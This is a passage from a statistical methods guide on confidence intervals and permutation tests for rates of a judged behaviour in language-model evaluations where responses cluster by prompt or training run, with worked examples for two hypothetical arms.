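|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The extra width is tolerable at arm A's ρ of about 0.4, but the bound wastes most of the data when the behaviour depends little on the prompt.

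### Where the bound fails or needs a change

The proof covers only the variance of the judged rate, not the shape of its distribution, and the Wilson interval is an approximation even for independent responses. Suppose that each prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour, and that 1.7% of prompts in the population always do. A batch of ten then has a 16% chance of containing at least one such prompt. Even with just one, the judged rate is 0.10 and the Wilson interval starts at 0.018, above the true rate, so coverage is only about 84%. Adding prompts doesn't remove this dip in coverage but moves it to lower rates, around 0.18/n. The interval errs by overstating a rare behaviour, which is less dangerous than understating it.

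For an arbitrary distribution, the Wilson version has a guaranteed coverage of only 74%, because Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of 1.96 standard deviations or more to 1/1.96², or 26%. Actual coverage is usually much higher, but anyone who needs guaranteed 95% coverage has to use one of the methods below.

Unequal numbers of responses require a different n if the evaluator reports the response-weighted rate. That rate is Σmᵢp̂ᵢ/Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of responses to prompt i. If the mᵢ are fixed in advance, its variance is at most μ(1 − μ)Σmᵢ²/(Σmᵢ)², so n must be replaced by

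(Σmᵢ)²/Σmᵢ²

When arm A's tenth prompt has 100 responses and the others have ten each, the effective number of prompts is 190²/10,900, or 3.3. The response-weighted rate of 0.48 then has a bound of [0.13, 0.86], whereas n = 10 would give [0.23, 0.75]. The reduction can be even greater in larger batteries. With 50 responses to each of 8 core prompts and 4 to each of 75 others, which resembles Nadaf's design, the 83 prompts count as only 23. The prompt-weighted rate needs no such correction because it gives every p̂ᵢ the same weight, so the proof applies unchanged.

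The prompts also have to be independent of each other. If arm A's ten prompts were really five requests, each in two close paraphrases, the right n would be 5 and the bound would be [0.04, 0.62]. The same goes for prompts that share a template. Independent prompts can still come from different pools. If an evaluator writes three medical prompts, three financial ones and four legal ones, the bound holds for the average over that mixture. The variance is then the average of the μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), divided by n, which can't exceed μ(1 − μ)/n for the overall average μ.

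The prompt-unit bound is unsuitable for a fixed battery because it accounts for the possibility of drawing ten different prompts. For arm A, it stays at [0.06, 0.51] even after a million responses. The interval for arm A's rate on its own ten prompts is 0.20 ± 0.06, and it narrows as the evaluator draws more responses.

### One response per prompt

The simplest way to get an exact guarantee is to keep one of the ten responses to each prompt, chosen at random, and discard the other nine. For a prompt drawn from the population, the chosen response is a hit with probability μ. The ten chosen marks are independent, so the number of hits has exactly a binomial distribution with n = 10, and the Clopper-Pearson interval covers μ at least 95% of the time, whatever ρ is.

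The result depends on the draw. For arm A, the possible outcomes are:

| Hits among the ten chosen responses | Share of draws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | [0, 0.31] |
| 1 | 25% | [0.00, 0.45] |
| 2 | 42% | [0.03, 0.56] |
| 3 | 23% | [0.07, 0.65] |
| 4 | 5% | [0.12, 0.74] |

An evaluator who tries several draws and reports the most convenient one loses the guarantee. It is safer to take the first response to each prompt, an option that *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) mentions. This also helps when the evaluator sampled some prompts more heavily because their early responses looked alarming, since that rule can distort a prompt's observed rate but can't affect its first response.

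A single draw uses only 10 of arm A's 100 marks, so the analyst can repeat the draw many times and average the estimates. Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed this in 2001 as within-cluster resampling. *Multiple outputation* (Follmann, Proschan and Leifer, 2003) developed the same idea for any method that needs independent data. ("Outputation" is the paper's word for throwing data out, as opposed to imputing it.) The variance of the averaged estimate is the average of the variances estimated within the draws, minus the variance of the estimates across draws. The subtraction removes the noise from choosing one response per prompt, which disappears when the analyst averages over all choices.

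We can do this exactly for arm A. With n − 1 = 9 in the denominator, the variance estimated within a draw averages 0.0168. The estimated rate has a variance of 0.0086 across draws. The difference is 0.0082, and its square root is 0.091, which matches the standard error of the prompt means from the previous section because the two formulas are algebraically identical for a plain rate. In *Multiple Outputation Permutation*, a set of slides on a related permutation method, Follmann and Fay also note that averaging over all draws reduces a permutation t-test to a test on cluster means.

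Averaging therefore recovers the precision but loses the guarantee, because the binomial distribution applies only to a single draw. An interval built from the averaged estimate has to rely on the normal or t approximation again. Averaging over a limited number of random draws can even produce a negative variance estimate, and *Novel Non-Negative Variance Estimator for (Modified) Within-Cluster Resampling* (2019) reports that this happens often in practice. For a judged rate, there is little reason to run the procedure, because the prompt means give the same answer with a one-line calculation. It is more useful for complicated statistics, such as the rank comparison in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022).

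Twice the average of several valid p-values is also a valid p-value, however they depend on each other, so p-values can be averaged without losing the guarantee. But the doubling widens the interval. Arm A's interval becomes [0, 0.65], and its lower limit is 0 because 4% of the draws contain no hits.

### Counting prompts with any hit, or with only hits

Another exact method uses all the marks without a random draw. A prompt's observed rate can't exceed 1, and it is 0 if the prompt has no hits. The probability that a prompt has at least one hit is therefore at least μ, so an upper limit for that probability is also an upper limit for μ. In arm A, five of the ten prompts have at least one hit, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.81.

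The lower limit uses the prompts in which every response is a hit, since the probability of such a prompt is at most μ. Arm A has none, so the lower limit is 0 and the interval is [0, 0.81].

This is much wider than any other interval for arm A, because a prompt with one hit in ten counts as much as a prompt with ten. More responses make the problem worse, because a prompt with a true rate of 1% has at least one hit in 100 responses 63% of the time. Setting a threshold t narrows the interval somewhat. If q is the probability that a prompt's observed rate exceeds t, then μ is at most t + (1 − t)q, because the prompts below the threshold contribute at most t each. With t = 0.3, two of arm A's prompts exceed the threshold, the upper limit for q is 0.56, and the upper limit for μ is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.69. The evaluator has to choose t before seeing the marks.

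### Hoeffding's inequality and fractional counts

Probability theory has general limits for averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, and prompt rates are such numbers. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. For 95% coverage, it gives

judged rate ± √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

With ten prompts the margin is 0.43, so arm A's interval, truncated at 0, is [0, 0.63]. The margin is the same for every judged rate because the formula allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a rate of 0.5. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take 738 prompts.

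Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper version that takes the rate into account. If the true rate is μ, the probability of a judged rate at least as far from μ as a, on the same side, is at most

[(μ/a)^a × ((1 − μ)/(1 − a))^(1 − a)]ⁿ

The interval consists of all candidates μ for which this limit is above 0.025 at a = 0.20. For arm A it is [0.01, 0.62]. The gain is mostly at the lower end.

Both versions are wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval for 2 hits in 10, which is [0.03, 0.56]. The ten prompt rates of arm A add up to exactly 2.0, but the Clopper-Pearson guarantee doesn't apply to that sum, or to a fractional one, because it requires a binomial count and a sum of prompt rates isn't binomial. The sum's variance is no larger than the binomial variance, which is what the prompt-unit bound relies on, but a distribution with a smaller variance can still have a larger tail.

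For example, suppose 2% of prompts have a rate of one half, all others have a rate of 0, and the evaluator draws so many responses that the observed rates match the true ones. The overall rate is 1%. The sum of ten prompt rates reaches 0.5 whenever at least one of the ten prompts has a rate of one half, which happens 18% of the time. A binomial count with ten trials and a rate of 1% must reach 1 to reach 0.5, which happens 10% of the time. The probability of reaching 0.5 is therefore nearly twice as large for the sum as for the binomial count, although the sum's variance is only about half as large.

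Bentkus (2004) proves in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that, at whole numbers, the tail probability of a sum of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is at most e (about 2.72) times the binomial tail. Between whole numbers, the same bound holds if the logarithm of the binomial tail is interpolated linearly. For a sum of 2.1, the interpolated tail is the tail at 2, raised to the power 0.9, times the tail at 3, raised to the power 0.1. Bentkus also proves that the plain binomial tail can't replace the interpolated one.

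Applying the theorem means computing the Clopper-Pearson limits with 0.025/e = 0.0092 in each tail instead of 0.025. Arm A's interval becomes [0.01, 0.62], practically the same as the one from Hoeffding's sharper version. With only ten prompts, the factor e widens the interval about as much as the theorem otherwise narrows it. Bentkus considers finding the best constant for independent variables a very difficult problem, and *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) improves on e somewhat.

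The theorem doesn't show that Clopper-Pearson with a fractional count has poor coverage. The Beta formula also smooths the tail between whole numbers, and in the example above a sum of 0.5 would not make it miss the true rate. The Korn-Graubard interval routinely uses fractional counts. But Clopper-Pearson is usually called "exact", and that label no longer applies when the count is fractional.

### Betting intervals

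Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the prompt-unit bound accounts for how spread out the prompt rates are. The method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) does, while keeping the guarantee. It tests every candidate rate c with an imaginary series of bets.

The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets against c, one prompt at a time. After a prompt with observed rate x, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ(x − c), where λ is the stake. A positive λ is a bet that the true rate is above c, and a negative λ is a bet that it is below. If c is the true rate, x − c is 0 on average, so the expected amount of money stays at one unit whatever the stakes. By Markov's inequality, the probability of finishing with 40 units or more is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. If the evaluator finishes with that much, c is implausible and is excluded from the interval.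 One series of bets on each side gives a total error probability of at most 5%.

For a bet that the true rate is below c, the stake must not exceed 1/(1 − c), or the money could become negative. Suppose the evaluator always stakes half of this maximum and tests c = 0.6 on arm A. The stake is then 1.25:

| Observed rate of the prompt | 0 (five prompts) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
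| Money multiplied by | 1.75 each | 1.625 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.75 |

The product is 41.3, just enough to exclude 0.6. Repeating the calculation for other candidates, and betting in the other direction for the lower limit, gives an interval of [0.04, 0.60]. The limits have no closed formula, a drawback that *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, but a computer can quickly check a fine grid of candidates.

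The interval depends heavily on the stake. With three quarters of the maximum instead of half, it is [0.03, 0.53]. Both intervals are valid, provided the evaluator chose the stake before looking at the marks. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend adaptive stakes, which are larger when the earlier prompts varied less, up to a cap of half or three quarters of the maximum. Adaptive stakes make the result depend on the order of the prompts, so the order must not depend on the marks. Arm A's table, for example, lists the prompts from the lowest rate to the highest, which would be an invalid order. Averaging the money over many random orders removes the dependence on order. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's experience with a related interval, this averaging made the result neither better nor worse.

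In their simulations, betting intervals were clearly narrower than Hoeffding's when the data had low variance and an asymmetric distribution. Judged rates often look like that when a behaviour is uncommon and ρ is moderate. The advantage largely disappeared for fair coin flips, which have the highest possible variance. No method can gain much there, because the data match the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

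The betting interval, unlike the others in this section, lets an evaluator keep adding prompts and stop once the interval is narrow enough. This works because the 2.5% limit applies to the probability of ever reaching 40 units, not just of finishing with them. The stakes must not depend on a planned number of prompts. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas provide such stakes, as well as a version for prompts drawn without replacement from a finite list.

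| Method | Arm A, 95% interval | Guarantee for any ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-unit bound, Wilson | [0.06, 0.51] | for the variance only |
| One response per prompt, if 2 are hits | [0.03, 0.56] | exact |
| Any-hit and all-hit counts | [0, 0.81] | exact |
| Hoeffding | [0, 0.63] | exact |
| Hoeffding, sharper version | [0.01, 0.62] | exact |
| Bentkus | [0.01, 0.62] | exact |
| Betting, half of the maximum stake | [0.04, 0.60] | exact |
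| Betting, three quarters of the maximum | [0.03, 0.53] | exact |

Here "exact" means that coverage is at least 95% with ten independent prompts, without approximation. The better exact methods give upper limits only slightly above the prompt-unit bound of 0.51, so guaranteeing coverage raises the upper limit only a little for data like arm A's. If the marks are available, I would rank betting first, though the first-response method is easier to explain and check.

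### Zero hits

When no response is a hit, the any-hit count is 0, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 0 in n prompts is valid without any approximation. The underlying inequality is short. A prompt with true rate pᵢ has no hits in m independent responses with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, which is at most 1 − pᵢ. Averaged over the population, this is at most 1 − μ, so n prompts produce no hits with a probability of at most (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.025 gives the upper limit

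1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For ten prompts, the limit is 0.31. Assuming ρ = 0.4, as in the previous section, gives 0.16 for the same data, so protecting against a higher ρ roughly doubles the limit. Using one response per prompt also gives 0.31, as does the sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality. Some other exact methods give looser limits here. The plain version of Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.43, and betting with half the maximum stake gives 0.47.

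Suppose 670 responses to 52 prompts contain no hits. Treating each prompt as one observation (n = 52) gives an upper limit of 0.068 from Clopper-Pearson and 0.069 from Wilson. Treating the 670 responses as independent gives 0.0055, about a twelfth of that. This limit can be far too low. If 5% of prompts in the population always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do, a sample of 52 prompts has a 7% chance of including none that trigger it. The upper limit would then be 0.55% when the true rate is 5%. Drawing 67,000 responses from the same number of prompts would leave that 7% chance unchanged but make the limit that assumes independence about 100 times smaller.

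As in the previous section, the smaller figure is valid only for a fixed battery. Here, it is an upper limit only for the response-weighted rate on those 52 prompts.

Since the lower limit is 0 anyway, some evaluators prefer a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% error on the upper side. For 52 prompts, this limit is 0.056, and the rule of three, 3/n, approximates it as 0.058. Either the one-sided or the two-sided limit is fine if the evaluator chooses it in advance and states the choice. With either limit, a small battery is not enough to support a strong safety claim. To put the upper limit at 1% without any assumption about ρ, an evaluator needs 368 independent prompts with no hits for the two-sided limit, or 299 for the one-sided limit.

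## Permutation tests for two arms with few prompts or few training runs

The prompt-unit bound is [0.06, 0.51] for arm A and, by the same formula, [0.12, 0.62] for arm B. The intervals largely overlap, but this is weak evidence on whether the arms differ, because both answered the same ten prompts. Arm B's rate is at least as high as arm A's on every prompt. A permutation test can use this consistent direction without estimating the variance between prompts.

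### Why rearranged data can serve as a yardstick

Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1935 with a tea tasting, retold in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague claims to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so a colleague who is only guessing has a 1/70 chance, or 0.014, of dividing them correctly. This is the p-value for a correct division, and calculating it takes only counting, with no normal distribution or standard error. E. J. G. Pitman developed the method further in three papers in 1937 and 1938.

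The same reasoning applies to two arms. If the arms don't differ, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and every possible rearrangement of the labels was as likely as the one the evaluator saw. With 64 possible rearrangements, the probability of seeing one of the two most extreme is 2/64. The p-value is the share of rearrangements, including the observed one, whose difference between arms is at least as large as the observed difference.

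Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that permutation assumes independent items. When the test is about a population of prompts, the ten responses to one prompt aren't independent, so each rearrangement has to move them together.

### Same prompts in both arms: the sign-flip test

1. For each prompt, subtract arm A's rate from arm B's.
2. Average these differences. For arms A and B the average is 0.12.
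3. Reverse the signs of some of the differences and average again. Reversing a prompt's sign amounts to exchanging the labels of all its responses.
4. Do this for all 2ⁿ patterns of signs, including the one that reverses nothing.
5. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from 0 as the observed one.

If some prompts are paraphrases of each other, the analyst averages them first and flips the cluster as a whole.

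The differences between arms B and A, in hits out of ten, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1. Reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the six nonzero differences matter, and they have 64 possible sign patterns. Only two patterns, all positive and all negative, give an average difference in rate as far from 0 as the observed 0.12, so p = 2/64 = 0.031.

### Different prompts in each arm: the label permutation test

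1. Compute one rate for each unit, which here means each prompt.
2. Take the difference between the two arms' average rates.
3. Put all the units' rates in one list and deal them out again to two arms of the original sizes.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, or for many random ones, and compute the difference each time.
5. The p-value is the share of divisions whose difference is at least as far from 0 as the observed one.

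Suppose arm B's ten rates had come from ten other prompts. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 rates into two groups of ten, and 85,048 of them give a difference of at least 0.12 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.46. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gives nearly the same p-value.

| Analysis of the same 200 marks | Standard error of the difference | Test statistic | p |
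|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled responses | 0.062 | z = 1.93 | 0.053 |
| Unpaired prompts, Welch | 0.147 | t = 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Unpaired prompts, label permutation | | | 0.46 |
| Paired prompts, t-test | 0.039 | t = 3.09 | 0.013 |
| Paired prompts, sign-flip | | | 0.031 |

The pooled analysis treats each arm as 100 independent responses. Its standard error is too large if the arms share their prompts and less than half the right size if they don't.

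Pairing helps because a provocative prompt raises both arms' rates, so most of the variation between prompts cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Across the ten prompts, the rates of arms A and B have a correlation of 0.96. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Measured in hits out of ten, this is 8.2 + 13.5 − 20.2, or about 1.5. An evaluator planning to compare two arms should therefore almost always give both the same prompts.

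When the arms have different prompts, the differences between prompts don't cancel, and they show up in the pooled test as differences between arms. Suppose both arms are the same model and, as in Miller's case, the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each arm gets its own ten prompts, with 100 responses to each. The true standard deviation of the difference is 0.130, but the pooled formula gives 0.022. The pooled test then finds a significant difference about 74% of the time, and more responses per prompt would raise that rate.

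### The add-one rule for random rearrangements

A computer can list every sign pattern for 20 prompts in seconds, but not for 80. The usual solution is to draw m random rearrangements and count the number b that are at least as extreme as the data. The obvious p-value, b/m, is wrong. It can be 0, which a complete enumeration never gives, because the observed arrangement is always one of those counted. Phipson and Smyth recommend

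p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement. If the arms don't differ, the observed arrangement is as likely as each of the m random ones to hold any given rank among the m + 1, so this p-value is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. If b/m is used instead and there are no ties, the error rate at a threshold α is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. For m = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the rate is 5.1%, which is harmless. For m = 100 and a threshold of 0.001, which an evaluator might use after testing 50 behaviours, the rate is 1%, ten times the threshold.

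Phipson and Smyth derived the rule by analogy with simulated data. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, consider that proof incomplete and add the missing condition that the rearrangements must form a group. This means that doing any two in succession gives another rearrangement in the set, and that each can be undone by one in the set. All sign patterns form a group, and so do all permutations of the labels. The patterns that flip exactly half of the prompts don't, and tests that use such balanced sets give too many false positives.

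The add-one rule is conservative when few distinct rearrangements exist, because random draws are then more likely to repeat the observed one. For a one-sided comparison of five units with five, when none of 100 random draws is as extreme as the data, Phipson and Smyth give an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the add-one rule gives 0.0099. Listing all 252 divisions gives 1/252, or 0.004, so listing them all is better when there are few units.

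With many prompts, the smallest p-value a permutation test can report therefore depends on the number of random draws. Nadaf, for example, tests prompt clusters with 10,000 permutations and describes the resulting p-values of 0.0001 as the limit of the test's resolution, not as estimates. With few prompts, the smallest p-value depends on the number of possible rearrangements, so taking more draws won't lower it.

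### The smallest attainable p-value

With n pairs, the result is most extreme when all differences have the same sign. Two of the 2ⁿ sign patterns are that extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. For two unpaired groups of equal size, it is 2 divided by the number of ways to split the units into two groups of that size.

| Design | Rearrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
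| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 pairs | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 pairs | 1,024 | 0.0020 |
| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |

With five prompts, no result can be significant at the 5% level, even if one arm always shows the behaviour and the other never does. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) also reports that its sign-flip test needs at least six clusters to have any power at the 5% level, and at least five at the 10% level.

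The table counts only pairs with a nonzero difference. Arms A and B share ten prompts, but four show no difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, not the 0.002 that ten nonzero differences would allow. This matters for rare behaviours. If only four of 50 prompts produce hits, all in one arm, the p-value can't be below 2/16, or 0.125.

Some ways around the limit are legitimate. A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value, to exactly 0.05 for three runs against three, but the evaluator must have fixed the direction beforehand. Adding units to the cheaper arm also helps. Three fine-tuned models against five baseline runs have 56 divisions, and twice the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.036. Statisticians can also reach a significance level of exactly 5% by randomising the decision, for example by rejecting with a probability of 0.8 when all five differences have the same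 sign, but few readers would accept a finding that depends on a random number.

A t-test has no such minimum p-value. Suppose three training runs of one recipe have judged rates of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and three of another have 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The label permutation test gives p = 0.10, and Welch's test gives about 0.01. Welch's p-value is smaller because the test assumes that the runs' rates are normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. For paired clusters, a slightly weaker assumption is enough. According to Ritzwoller and colleagues, Ibragimov and Müller showed in 2010 that a t-test on cluster estimates keeps its error rate below 5% with as few as two clusters, even if their variances differ, provided that each estimate is approximately normal. In the three-run example, the gap between the recipes is so wide that most readers would believe it under either test. When a t-test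 gives 0.03 and a permutation test can't go below 0.10, the evaluator should report both numbers and state the t-test's normality assumption.

### Prompts or training runs as the unit

So far each arm has been one model. Often the claim is broader, for instance that training on bad medical advice makes models more harmful than training on good advice. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second run of the same recipe gives a different model. The random choices in a run affect all of its responses, whatever the prompt.

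The unit should be whatever the evaluator would sample again to check the claim. A company choosing which of two finished models to release can treat prompts as units, because users will get one of those two models. To test a claim about the training recipe, the evaluator needs to treat training runs as units. With one run per recipe, there are only two arrangements of the labels, both equally extreme, so p is 1 even with a million responses. A sign-flip test over prompts might give p = 0.0001 for the same data, but it would show only that these two models differ, and two runs of the same recipe might differ too.

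Usually every run answers the same prompts, so runs and prompts are crossed. The standard way to handle this is to average over whichever factor is not the unit:

- For a claim about the recipes on this battery, average each run over all prompts and permute the labels of the runs.
- For a claim about these particular models on new prompts, average each prompt over the runs within each arm, subtract, and flip the signs of the prompts.

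Permuting the runs gives an exact test of the hypothesis that the recipe makes no difference at all, even if the prompts are a small sample. If the two recipes are equivalent, their runs are exchangeable whichever prompts the evaluator picked.

It is harder to show that the recipes differ on average over both new runs and new prompts. Each test leaves out one source of variation, and requiring both to be significant only partly corrects this. Suppose the runs and the prompts each add the same variance to the difference, and the true average difference is 0. The standard deviation of the difference is then √2 times what either test uses. With many runs and prompts, both tests reject about 17% of the time instead of 5%. It is safer to add the two squared standard errors, one from the variation between runs and one from the variation between prompts, and use the square root of the sum in a t-test.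 This counts some of the response noise twice, which widens the interval slightly.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies a similar crossed design. Language models play consumers who say whether they would buy sneakers or boots, and all these personas see the same paraphrases of each message. An odd paraphrase shifts many personas in the same direction, so the personas aren't independent, and the usual tests across personas reject the null hypothesis far too often. Helm and Priebe instead average over personas and run a sign-flip test on the paraphrase averages.

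In their experiments, spending the budget on more paraphrases gave more power than spending it on repeated questions. Part of the gain from using 20 paraphrases instead of five arises because a test with five can't reach p = 0.05. For the same reason, their theorem that power approaches 1 as personas are added, for any number of paraphrases, can't hold at the 5% level with five or fewer paraphrases. Their algorithm also computes the p-value as b/m, without the add-one correction.

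Evaluators sometimes pair training runs across recipes by giving both runs in a pair the same random seed. Pairing is worthwhile only if the shared seed makes the two runs resemble each other. It also reduces the number of possible rearrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25 with three pairs, compared with 0.10 with three unpaired runs of each recipe.

When the units fall into known groups, the analyst should also permute labels only within each group. For example, if each arm has three medical and three financial prompts, all different, permuting within each topic leaves 20 × 20 = 400 divisions instead of 924. That is a small loss, and it prevents an arrangement that puts all the medical prompts in one arm.

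### Permuting responses within prompts for a fixed battery

For a claim about a fixed battery, the responses to one prompt are independent, so the test can move single responses, as long as each stays with its prompt:

1. For each prompt, put both arms' marks in one pile, which makes 20 marks for arms A and B.
2. Deal ten of them at random to each arm.
3. When all the prompts are done, compute the difference between the arms' rates.
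4. Repeat many times and apply the add-one rule.

The exact p-value for arms A and B is 0.014. A single prompt's 20 marks can be split evenly between the two arms in 184,756 ways, so a small p-value is possible even with five prompts or one.

The within-prompt test's result applies only to the prompts tested. Suppose a change to a model raises the rate by 0.1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, so the population average doesn't change. An evaluator draws ten prompts and collects 10,000 responses per arm for each. Unless the ten split five and five, their average difference isn't 0, and the within-prompt test has enough responses to detect it. The test therefore finds a significant difference in about 75% of such evaluations. These findings are correct for the ten prompts drawn, but they are false positives for the population. The sign-flip test on the same data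 rejects about 5% of the time, as it should when the average difference in the population is 0.

Strictly, the within-prompt test checks whether the arms have equal rates on every prompt in the battery. It can also test whether their average rates across the battery are equal, if both arms have the same number of responses per prompt. When the arms have rates p and q on a prompt, pooling their responses gives each mark a variance that exceeds the average of the two true variances by (p − q)²/4. The rearranged differences therefore vary at least as much as the real ones, so any error makes the test too cautious.

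### Identical distributions and equal averages

A permutation test's guarantee applies to the hypothesis that arm labels are exchangeable. When the arms use different prompts, this means that prompt rates have the same distribution in both arms. Evaluators usually care about a weaker hypothesis, that the average rates are equal. Two arms with very different distributions can have the same average. For example, one arm might show a behaviour 20% of the time on every prompt, while the other always shows it on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. For paired studies, *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016) distinguishes similarly between Fisher's sharp null hypothesis, under which the treatment changes no unit's outcome, and Neyman's weak null hypothesis, under which the average effect is zero.

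Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show when the difference matters. Let arm 1 have n₁ prompts whose rates have variance v₁, and arm 2 have n₂ prompts with variance v₂. In large samples,

true variance of the difference = v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂
variance across the rearrangements = v₁/n₂ + v₂/n₁

The sample sizes are swapped because permuting mixes both arms' prompts together. The two expressions agree if the arms have equal variances or equal numbers of prompts. Otherwise the test can err badly. With ten prompts of variance 0.08 in one arm and 40 of variance 0.01 in the other, the true variance of the difference in averages is 0.00825, but its variance across rearrangements is only 0.003. By the normal approximation, a two-sided 5% test then rejects about 24% of the time when the true averages are equal.

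Such an error can also reverse the direction of the difference. If arm 1's average is very slightly lower, arm 1 will still test as significantly higher about 12% of the time. Ritzwoller and colleagues consider directional errors dangerous because a researcher who rejects the null hypothesis then says which arm is higher.

Chung and Romano's remedy is to studentize, which means dividing the difference by its estimated standard error:

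S = (average of arm 1 − average of arm 2)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances of the prompt rates, which the analyst recomputes for every rearrangement. The test remains exact if the distributions are identical, and in large samples it also has the right error rate when only the averages are equal. It takes one more line of code and should be the default for unpaired arms of unequal size. The large-sample property may not hold with small arms, so using an equal number of prompts in each arm is better protection.

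Sign-flip tests have a different weakness because they require the differences to be symmetric around 0. This holds if the arms are interchangeable, but it can fail even when the average difference is 0. Suppose a patch fixes one kind of failure completely and makes everything else slightly worse, so that the failure rate falls by 0.9 on a tenth of prompts and rises by 0.1 on the rest, for an average change of 0. A random sample of ten prompts has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of the prompts that improved. All ten differences are then +0.1, and the test gives p = 0.002 for a harmful average effect that doesn't exist.

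Studentizing doesn't help here, since Cai and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the sign-flip test's results for a single quantity. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that asymmetry stops mattering as the number of differences grows, but ten prompts are far too few for that. According to *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), a symmetry assumption is unavoidable with a small, fixed number of clusters because each cluster's variance can't be determined from the data.

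Symmetry is easier to defend when each cluster is large. According to Ritzwoller and colleagues, Canay, Romano and Shaikh proved in 2017 that the sign-flip test is approximately valid for a small, fixed number of clusters if each contains enough data for its own estimate to be roughly normal. A normal distribution is symmetric whatever its variance, so the variances can differ between clusters. This suits a benchmark with eight topics and hundreds of prompts in each. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *FDE-Bench*, a test of software deployment, flipping signs over 14 families of tasks.

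The theorem also assumes that every cluster estimates the same difference. With a thousand responses to each of ten prompts, each prompt's observed difference is nearly normal around that prompt's own true difference. If these true differences vary, as in the patch example, the test depends on whether they are symmetric across prompts, and collecting more responses per prompt does not change that.

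### An interval for the difference

For paired prompts, the sign-flip test gives an interval for the difference in the same way that the wild cluster bootstrap did for a single rate. The analyst subtracts a candidate difference δ from every prompt's difference and reruns the test. The 95% interval contains every δ that gives a p-value above 0.05.

Cai and colleagues prove that the accepted values always form a single interval and give formulas for its ends. When all prompts count equally, the ends are averages of subsets of the differences. Ten differences have 1,023 nonempty subsets. If δ is below the overall average, its p-value is 2(k + 1)/1,024, where k is the number of subsets whose average is at most δ. This exceeds 0.05 once k reaches 25, so the lower limit is the 25th smallest subset average. The same argument for δ above the overall average shows that the upper limit is the 25th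 largest.

For arms A and B, 15 subsets contain only zeros, the next two average 0.02, and the next eight average 0.025. The lower limit is the 25th smallest average, 0.025, and the upper limit is 0.20. The paired t-test gives [0.03, 0.21]. The subset interval is much more informative than the two overlapping bounds at the start of this section, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average. That can only be roughly true here, because prompts that almost never trigger the behaviour in either arm can hardly show a difference of 0.12.

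For unpaired arms, the analyst subtracts δ from every rate in one arm and permutes the labels. With three runs per arm, the p-value is at least 0.10 for every δ, so the 95% interval covers every possible difference. The p-value equals 0.10 only if subtracting δ leaves the two groups completely separated, so the 90% interval can be worked out by hand. For the runs above, it extends from the difference between the closest pair, 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, to the difference between the most distant pair, 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33. An evaluator with three runs per recipe can report this interval, but it assumes that the recipe shifts all runs by the same amount, which is doubtful when one recipe's runs vary five times as much as the other's.

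### Holm's correction and coarse tests

An evaluation that tests several behaviours has several chances of a false positive. Holm's correction (1979) keeps the probability of one or more false positives at or below 5%. With k tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

With k comparisons, Holm's procedure can't reject anything if the smallest p-value each test can reach is above 0.05/k. With six prompts that minimum is 0.031, which is low enough for one behaviour. With two behaviours the first threshold is 0.025, so the procedure would reject nothing even if both behaviours differed as much as possible on all six prompts. The same is true of four training runs against four. Eight pairs, or five runs against five, allow up to six comparisons. Ten pairs allow 25, if none of the differences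 is zero.

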